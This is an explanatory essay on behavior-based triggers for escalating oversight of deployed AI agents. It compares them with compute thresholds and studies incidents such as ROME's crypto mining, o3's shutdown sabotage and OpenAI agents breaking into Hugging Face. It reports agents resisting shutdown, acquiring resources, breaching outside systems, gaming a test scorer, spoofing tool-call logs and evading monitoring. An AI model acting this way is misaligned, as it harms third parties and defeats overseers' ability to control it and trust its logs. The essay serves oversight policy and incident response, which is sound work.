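# Behavior-based incident triggers for escalating oversight of deployed AI agents

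## What a behavior-based trigger is, and how it differs from a compute threshold

A behavior-based trigger is a rule that starts a duty when someone observes an AI agent doing a specified thing, such as copying itself to another machine, obtaining money it was not granted for its task, or evading the programs that monitor it. The duty may be to report or investigate the act, or to restrict or pause the agent. The best-known rules for advanced AI instead use compute thresholds. Under a compute threshold, a duty applies to a model because its training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, whatever the model does afterwards. Road law has both kinds of rule. It requires a special license to drive a heavy truck, regardless of how well the person drives, and it requires all drivers to stop after a collision.

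An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal (a text window for giving a computer commands). It consists of a model, usually a large language model, and scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes the model's output to the tools and the tools' results back to the model. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that much of an agent's power comes from the scaffolding, and that a base model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once a developer places it in a tool-using loop with lasting memory and outside resources. Two agents built on the same model may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

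An agent is deployed when it is used on real tasks or connected to real systems, including inside the company that built it. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the most advanced models, defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A coding agent used only by a laboratory's own engineers is not deployed in that sense, but an incident report under the law must still state whether the incident involved internal use.

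An incident is an event in which an agent's conduct did harm or went beyond what the agent had permission to do. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an agent obtains the password to a hospital's patient records, but a network fault cuts the connection before it opens any. Nobody has been harmed, but most people would want the hospital to know. California law uses the term "critical safety incident" and European Union law uses "serious incident", and it matters a great deal whether these terms cover near misses.

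### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the rated speed.

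Two compute thresholds matter in current law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission). A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, and the EU's AI Office may designate a model below the threshold. The US Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it lapsed when the federal government revoked the order.

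California's threshold is ten times the European one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If those estimates are right, both models fall between the two thresholds. However, they are outside estimates, and a developer's own count under SB 53 could be higher.

The main advantage of compute as a measure is that developers know the figure early, because they have to reserve chips before starting a training run of this size. Erben and colleagues think that a developer can typically tell one to three weeks before the final run begins whether the model will exceed the threshold. The AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the authorities once they know, so a regulator can learn of a model before it exists. Other measures are available only later. Capability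 tests require a trained model, user counts require a released one, and observed misbehavior requires an agent that has already acted.

Compute is also hard to fake. For a given training method, a developer who uses fewer operations to evade the threshold gets a weaker model. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design. Because operations cost money, a compute threshold also exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Their claim that compute is hard to hide has since weakened. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a developer who spread a 10^25 run over many small sites with ordinary 100-megabit connections would pay about three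 times the centralized cost, which is expensive but hardly prohibitive.

All this supports using compute only as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter": it picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations then determine which safeguards those models need. They explain that it can do no more because compute correlates only loosely with loss (a model's error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles the legislature cites in SB 53, similarly defends thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

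### What the number misses

Soon after governments introduced compute thresholds, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model trained on enough text can use a great deal of compute, so comparing parameters is not quite the same as comparing operations. Her broader point about efficiency still holds, and defenders of compute rules conceded it at the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepted that better hardware and software would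 make such rules less effective over the years. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had mistaken the threshold's function, since a threshold that only selects models for examination need not measure their risk well.

A compute threshold does need to catch the right models, however, and developers can stay below it by building on existing ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten, and that enlarging an existing model instead of starting afresh saves 20 to 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos add that these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

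The largest leak opens after training has ended. A model can work longer on each task, trying many answers or reasoning at length, and the extra operations (inference compute, in the jargon) count toward neither threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

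If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, spends ten thousand times the usual compute on a task, the gain is four orders of magnitude times 0.7, or 2.8. The model then performs roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, well above both thresholds. Ord notes that many techniques plateau long before that point, though he also observed that developers were quickly raising the plateau.

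Ord sees a problem in principle with lawmakers adding inference to the compute total. The compute threshold regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a total that included inference would depend on what each user does with the model on each occasion. That seems right, and it marks the main difference between the two approaches. A behavior-based trigger is a rule about use. It responds to something an agent has done, so it doesn't need a forecast of what a model of a given size might be able to do.

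Tools and scaffolding raise the same problem for agents in particular. Heim and Koessler accepted in 2024 that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. By September 2026, Ansari had rejected the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but still recommended the threshold as a first screen. None of the three regimes that Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, attaches any duty to inference.

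A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, including some that few people still worry about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think the threshold works best when it selects the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they advised the EU to raise it to 10^26. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had not committed to any update as of April 2026. Raising the threshold would save the regulator some work, but it would not address capable systems below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold stay harmless.

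A legislature can use both approaches. SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers must report and a list of events to determine what they must report. It is harder to say whether behavior-based triggers could ever replace the threshold, because that depends on whether misbehavior appears early enough for the triggers to be useful.

### From act to release

A behavior-based trigger requires six steps: an act, its detection, a judgment of the act against a threshold, a report, an escalation of oversight, and a release from that oversight.

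A forty-person firm uses an agent to match invoices against bank payments every night. The agent has access to the accounts and a company card, and is instructed to pay routine software bills. One night the job runs slowly, so the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, rents a server for $90 a month on the company card, and moves the work there. The invoices are matched correctly, but nobody approved the server. This is an example of unauthorized resource acquisition, a type of act that many proposed triggers would name. It means that an agent obtains computing power, money, credentials or access that its task did not grant.

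An office manager discovers the incident nineteen days later while reading the card statement. An alert on new cloud accounts would have cut the delay to minutes, but the firm had no reason to set one up.

Someone then has to judge whether the event meets the threshold. The instruction is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the server counts as a routine software bill. The manager has the statement, the provider's invoice, and the agent's log if the firm kept it. If the rule requires harm, the review ends here, with $90 gone and the books accurate. It continues under a pre-harm trigger, which applies whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

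One problem is deciding who should report the incident. The accounting firm knows what the agent had permission to do. The company that sold the agent can see whether the same thing has happened to other customers, and the developer of the underlying model may know of similar acts in quite different products. The cloud provider knows only that a card payment cleared. Suppose the duty falls on the firm and the rule allows fifteen days from discovery, the period SB 53 gives developers to report a critical safety incident. The authority might not hear of the server until day thirty-four, and copies of the firm's bank records may have sat on a machine that nobody was watching all that time.

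Escalation could mean taking away the card, suspending the agent, requiring the seller to check every other customer or, in a graver case, officially ordering the product shut down. The step rule-makers most easily forget is release, when these restrictions are lifted. Someone must say what would justify giving the card back. This might be evidence that the payment tool now waits for a person's approval, and a month of work on dummy accounts in which the agent rents nothing.

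The act would have been the same whether the agent ran on a large model or a small one, but many of the reporting duties now in force apply only to models above a training-compute threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below 10^26 operations but does not require it. The AI Act's serious-incident duty for general-purpose models applies only to those it classes as posing systemic risk. A bookkeeping agent may well run on a smaller model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

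The invented case is also simpler than the real ones because its agent was a finished product in a customer's hands. Many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began in training or testing and spread to real systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. A rule limited to released products does not cover an agent still in training or testing, even when it breaks into a company that has no part in either.

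## Which behaviors should count

A behavior-based trigger needs a list of behaviors that an engineer can identify from an agent's log, the time-stamped record of the commands it ran, the files it changed, and the network connections it opened. For example, an engineer can tell from a log that an agent rented a server, but not that it "went rogue".

A bipartisan US Senate bill from September 2025 uses a looser definition of a loss-of-control scenario. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the definition includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200.

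Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of a goal the model learned by mistake) and drift (a gradual loss of good conduct after release). The report borrows a distinction from military intelligence. An indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened, so a trigger can respond only to indications.

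All seven behaviors warrant concern, but some are explanations of what an agent did rather than acts that a log would record. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. Every training run had looked like a success, so no single log would have revealed the misgeneralization. Resource acquisition is much easier to detect, because the signs their report lists include unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests, which both leave log entries.

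The report also grades the situation from Level 0 (no indications anywhere) to Level 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised). These levels would make a poor trigger because careful readers can reach different grades from the same facts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three sets of incidents from last summer at Level 2. In one of them, an agent used invented online identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The Institute found three indicators in that case: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Yet its schema lists two or more indicators in the same system as a sign of Level 3, and three or more in a single case as a sign of Level 4.

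### Five acts and their innocent neighbors

The definitions below rely on comparing the log with the grant, which is whatever the operator wrote down about what the agent may do, with which resources and for what purpose. Without a written grant, most of the distinctions can't be made.

Self-replication means that an agent makes or starts a working copy of itself, on any machine, without authorization. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) define it more narrowly, as deploying a complete replica, including the model's weights (its trained parameters), on other machines without human supervision. That definition is too narrow for a trigger, because many commercial agents call a model over the internet and never hold its weights. Such an agent could start a second instance of its scaffolding without copying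 any weights.

An authorized backup copies the same files, but the copy doesn't run and is stored where the backup policy specifies. Automatic scaling, in which a service starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, is harder to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues told agents to keep an online service fast under a growing load, without telling them to replicate. Starting extra copies was the normal solution, and Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten of their trials. Qwen started more copies than needed in every trial, for a total of 66, while Claude never exceeded the number needed and started 20 in total.

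Counting surplus copies doesn't show whether they were authorized. In a variant of the test, the instructions also forbade the agents to consume the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the job. Claude Sonnet 4 started its 20 copies anyway, and its score for overuse stayed at zero. Permission to make copies therefore needs a limit, and a copy beyond that limit should count even if it was useful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every copy when it is created. The engineer would then only have to look for running copies that aren't in the register.

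A trigger for self-replication might not fire often at first. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the measured capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Unauthorized resource acquisition means obtaining resources outside the agent's grant, as the invoice agent did when it rented its server. It appears in the log as a new account, credential, permission or payment that the grant does not cover. The most similar innocent behavior is asking for a resource. An agent that requests more memory and waits for a person's answer has obtained nothing, even if the request is unusual. A retry after an error may also double the computing bill while staying within the grant.

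Monitor evasion is when an agent hides or disguises what it does from the people or programs watching it. It may turn off logging, alter the logs, or move its work to a channel nobody watches. Ordinary software also deletes old logs to save disk space, but it follows a preset schedule and removes everything of a certain age, whereas evasion tends to remove the entries about a particular act. Since those entries may be gone, the engineer needs a second record that the agent cannot write to.

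Intrusion means that an agent gains access to someone else's system without the owner's permission. The operator's permission isn't enough, because an operator can't authorize access to other people's computers. An agent that innocently retries a failed login repeats the same request to the same address with the same credentials, whereas trying credentials nobody gave it after a refusal is not an innocent retry. A commissioned security test looks exactly like an intrusion in the log and differs only in having the owner's consent.

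Resistance to shutdown means that an agent prevents, delays or undoes an authorized instruction to stop. In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, recounted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, but some models still did it. An agent that finishes saving a file before it closes should not count, nor should a separate program that restarts whatever has crashed. To identify resistance, reviewers need a log showing that the instruction arrived and that the agent then interfered with it.

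An agent may also keep running because it cannot stop. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task. The command it used didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. An engineer who checked only how long the run lasted would have concluded that the agent was trying to keep going.

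### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, mainly describes how the team built ROME, a model for agents. It also reports in one passage that an agent opened an unapproved connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

The team found out when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations came back at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent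 was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the steps that had caused it.

The account does not give a date, the number of violations or the amount of computing power lost. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The passage attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. However, the passage appears in a part of the paper about preparing training data, and the team prepared some of that data by running several different models as agents. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model.

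The usual definition of resource acquisition does not cover the mining. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe efforts to obtain "external resources", but the agent used processors that its team had already assigned to the training run. The mining counts only if the grant specifies a purpose as well as a quantity, so that processors granted for coding tasks are not also granted for earning currency.

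The outside connection was a reverse tunnel, which a machine inside the network opens outward and a machine outside can then use to reach back in. The task did not grant this access. It is less clear that the tunnel evaded monitoring. The team warns that such a tunnel can weaken supervision, but the passage doesn't report that anyone lost track of the agent, and the firewall evidently detected the traffic.

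### Attempt or effect

A drafter has to decide whether the agent must succeed. An out-of-scope attempt is an action beyond the agent's permission, and an out-of-scope effect is such an action that succeeded. Bouke relates the two at each step of a run:

e = a × b

Here e is the probability of an out-of-scope effect, a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt through. In one study he cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and carried them out in 41 percent, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in a prohibited action. In another, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt but only 3 had an effect. The difference in effects came mostly from what the environment allowed, so a rule based on effects would make the second group look far safer even though its agents attempted prohibited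 actions slightly more often.

Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In each of the incidents, which are publicly documented and include the intrusion into Hugging Face, an agent used tools to produce or attempt an effect its operator had not authorized. The evaluations are benchmarks and studies of agents that act over several steps. They measure behaviors such as unauthorized actions, cheating, and whether an agent stops when a task is impossible.

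Twenty of the 22 incidents had an effect outside the permitted scope, and the other two were experiments designed to keep the effects within it. Nineteen of the 22 involved open network access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Reports written after a successful attempt describe that attempt, so they don't show how many failed attempts came before it. The evaluations add little information about failed attempts, because only 23 of the 102 distinguish a blocked attempt from a successful one.

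In the ROME case, an effect rule covers the mining and the tunnel. It covers the probes of the internal network only if one of them got in, which the paper does not specify. If the firewall had stopped all the traffic, an effect rule would not have required a report, but an attempt rule still would have, because the agent would have made the same attempts.

Reporting every blocked attempt would overwhelm an authority with trivial cases. Bouke cites a study of coding agents under a strict permission policy, in which agents were blocked in 33 percent of 2,051 trials. A sensible compromise is to log all attempts but individually report only those involving self-replication, intrusion, monitor evasion or resistance to shutdown, where innocent explanations are fewer. For resource acquisition, a report could wait until the agent has obtained or diverted something. The ROME mining would still be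 reported under this rule, but a refused request for a larger server would not.

Bouke also proposes a minimum content for every incident report:

- whether the agent could have completed its task within its permissions;
- whether it had a way to stop or call for help, and whether it used that way, failed to use it, or tried and could not;
- what allowed the effect, such as open network access, an exposed credential or a public channel;
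- how many agents took part, and how they shared information;
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

The first item matters because at least six of the 22 incidents began with a task that the agent could not complete within its scope. Nine reports don't include enough information to tell. A second reader classified the incidents independently and agreed with the first on this item only 55 percent of the time, mostly because one reader inferred an answer and the other declined to. Bouke doesn't claim his collection is complete, and it doesn't include ROME. The ROME paper would satisfy only part of the list. It explains that the tasks did not require the mining or the tunnel, but omits the dates, the number of agents and any way the agent had to stop.

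### Whether intent or deception must be shown

Some rules require intent, or something like it. One clause of SB 53, for example, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer. Bouke instead counts any action outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt, whatever the agent intended.

Intent is hard to establish even when the agent's reasoning is on record. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a Claude model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. The model published a malicious software package, which ran on fifteen real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that the model had first written in its reasoning that this would be an attack on the real internet and was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. If the rule required an intent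 to attack a real target, Anthropic could reasonably argue that the event did not count. A rule based on the act would count the event and leave the question of what the agent believed to the investigation.

An agent's own explanation is poor evidence. Some models in Palisade's experiments claimed to have complied with a shutdown while describing what they had done to prevent it.

A rule can define deception without reference to motive, as the agent telling a person something that the log contradicts. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the model had discovered deception as a useful strategy, but the facts they give don't establish that. The claim about recovery may have been an error, since language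 models often state falsehoods with confidence. The fake records are harder to explain innocently. An engineer can verify both mismatches without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive, and a rule could treat them as grounds for a stronger response once the duty to report has begun.

A reporting rule that requires deception would exclude the ROME case, because the paper describes no false statement to anyone. If the rule requires intent, it is unclear whether the case would count, because the team calls the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects" of training. That could mean that the agent sought money as a means to some end, or that training happened to reward a useless habit.

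### Behavior that a test provokes

SB 53's deception clause also excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behavior. Such an exemption makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke agents to find out what they will do. If every provoked act counted, Palisade's runs with o3 would have produced 79 reports, which would give a company a reason to test less.

The wording of the exemption greatly affects which incidents count. Twelve of Bouke's 22 incidents happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. In three more, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. Only one, the deleted database, involved a deployed agent, so it is the only incident left if a rule exempts everything before deployment. A rule that exempts only provoked behavior clearly removes the two contained experiments, but the parties can argue about many of the rest. For example,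 several of the evaluations were security tests that testers designed to make an agent hack something, but not to make it hack a stranger.

The case of the invented identities falls in this disputed area. It happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had permitted internet access and had the models' safeguards against misuse switched off. The maintainer whom the agent pressed to accept its code was a real person who had no part in the test. The exemption would work better if it covered only provoked behavior whose effects stay inside the test environment, so that anything affecting an outside person or system would count.

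Nobody designed the ROME run to provoke mining, so an exemption for provoked behavior would not cover it, but an exemption for all training would. The team later built test tasks that deliberately tempt the agent to misbehave, such as a coding job that nudges it toward changing protected system files. If the agent changes the files in a sealed environment, the team has its test result and no incident to report. The trigger should apply when an agent makes the same change unprompted on a server that other people rely on, even if the agent is still in training.

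## How the behavior comes to light

A behavior-based trigger does nothing until someone notices the act and recognizes what it is. The detection delay is the time between an agent's act and a responsible person learning of it. An alarm does not end that delay if nobody reads it, or if the person who reads it dismisses it as harmless. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the same behavior on three occasions. They still took nine days to learn of the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had announced it.

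### What each observer can see

The developer can see the most because it can record all of a model's inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. These logs show failed attempts as well as successful ones, and a second model can search them when there are too many for people to read. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for tracing the causes of agent incidents, notes that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. It also cites evidence that a model penalized for writing about cheating can learn to hide it. Developers also lack some records, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default.

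Network and cloud alarms detect connections, logins and permission changes. They don't rely on the agent's reasoning, so they work even when that reasoning is misleading or missing. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the ROME agent, but the alerts alone did not show whether an agent or an outside attacker had caused it. Alarms also cover only the systems where they are installed.

The victim of an intrusion has a strong reason to investigate, and it can see what happened to its own machines. But it can't see the agent's instructions or reasoning, and it often can't tell whose agent it was.

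Outside evaluators who run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute does, can keep a full record of those runs, but they cannot see what the same model does for customers. Independent security researchers sometimes find problems in finished products. In 2025 they reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories left out the information needed to explain why the agent had complied.

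Users sometimes notice what an agent has done and post about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* takes one of its examples from a 2024 social media post by Buck Shlegeris about an agent with remote access to a user's computer, which made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable. Posts like this can reveal behavior that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. They are a poor basis for estimating how common the behavior is, because people tend to post what is strange or funny, and a widely used model will be the subject of more posts even if it misbehaves no more often than others. Screenshots also rarely include the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and they are easy to crop or fake.

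Journalists usually learn of the behavior from one of the other observers. Two public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, take their cases from news articles. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack the logs, system details and tool information that would show what caused an incident. They also would not normally include a near miss that stayed inside a company.

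### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

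OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that traces the behavior back to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet through the server. That day, other agents used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face, during what OpenAI considers unrelated work. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response by the team.

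On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the internal network for open ports, the numbered entry points through which computers accept connections. The responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

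The server failed late on July 4 under the load of the agents' activity. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorized account and programs the agents had installed, and took the server offline. They rebuilt it with the known routes closed, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or understand its significance.

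### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and set up a new message board the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They attribute about 95 percent of the attacking agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

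The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday, July 11, and ran their own commands there that afternoon. In under thirteen hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle uploaded datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

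Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out the security signals that matter. Its team cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, about two and a half days after the first data had leaked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the hour of detection. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

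Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model the system used. Its staff had first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

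On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. It did so as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own discovery began two days later, on July 19, with a different event. Agents were by then taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. Nobody had reason yet to link the alert to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

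On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

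Even then, the agents' purpose was unclear to the victim. An engineer who worked on Hugging Face's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. Both explanations involve cheating, but a developer who believed only OpenAI's might protect the solutions and leave the scorer exposed.

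### Why OpenAI's monitoring missed it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On June 27, the problem was failure to act. The tool worked and the responders correctly described what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff did not treat it as a reason to stop. A better sensor would not have helped, but a written rule requiring a report to senior staff when supposedly isolated agents communicate might have prevented this failure.

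From July 8 onward, the problem was a lack of alarms. OpenAI's chronology lists none between July 5 and July 19, and the entire attack on Hugging Face took place between those dates. The alarm that led to the discovery concerned OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not touched those systems, OpenAI might well have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's investigators instead.

The logs had contained the relevant reasoning all along. Over 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI had automated review of chains of thought, but had concentrated it on models used for coding inside the company rather than on training and testing. When it searched the training records after the incident, it found that cheating had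 increased over the runs that contributed to the attack. In one of those runs, the agents' unauthorized communication had also become more serious.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, this is OpenAI's own assessment of a monitor it expanded after learning what to look for, and it does not include a false-alarm rate. The page would also have helped only if the security team had acted on it.

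The agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so many also looked for ways to make those transcripts misleading. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their collection, in which an agent had falsified a tool call, the logged request to run a command. In one, the log shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, and the reasoning they read was about deceiving the automatic scorer, never people. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the two findings concern different runs. For a trigger that depends on logs, the 96 transcripts matter more, because a monitor reading them would have seen a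 command that never ran.

### How long the delays were

The table gives the delays for four episodes in the same affair, using the dates published by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Act | Began | Who noticed, and when | Detection delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training use a message board | May 12 | A team at OpenAI, around May 26 | About 2 weeks | August 5 |
| Agents take over the package server | June 26 | OpenAI's responders, July 5, after an outage | 9 days | By August 26 |
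| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, July 20 | About 2 days for the victim, 9 for the developer | July 16; OpenAI's role July 21 |
| Agents steal the rebuilt server's signing key | July 13 | OpenAI, July 19–20, after an alarm | 6 to 7 days | By August 26 |

The August 5 disclosure was a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The public learned of the first two episodes, the ones that could have served as a warning, roughly two to three months after they happened. The break-in at Hugging Face became public within days because the victim, an outside company, chose to announce it, but nobody outside OpenAI could have announced the message board.

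Other affected parties may have waited longer than Hugging Face to be told. On July 9, agents took over an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and began storing stolen files in someone else's account on another service. OpenAI's chronology does not record when OpenAI informed either account holder. OpenAI did report the first flaw in the package server to the software's maker on July 6, a day after finding the damage.

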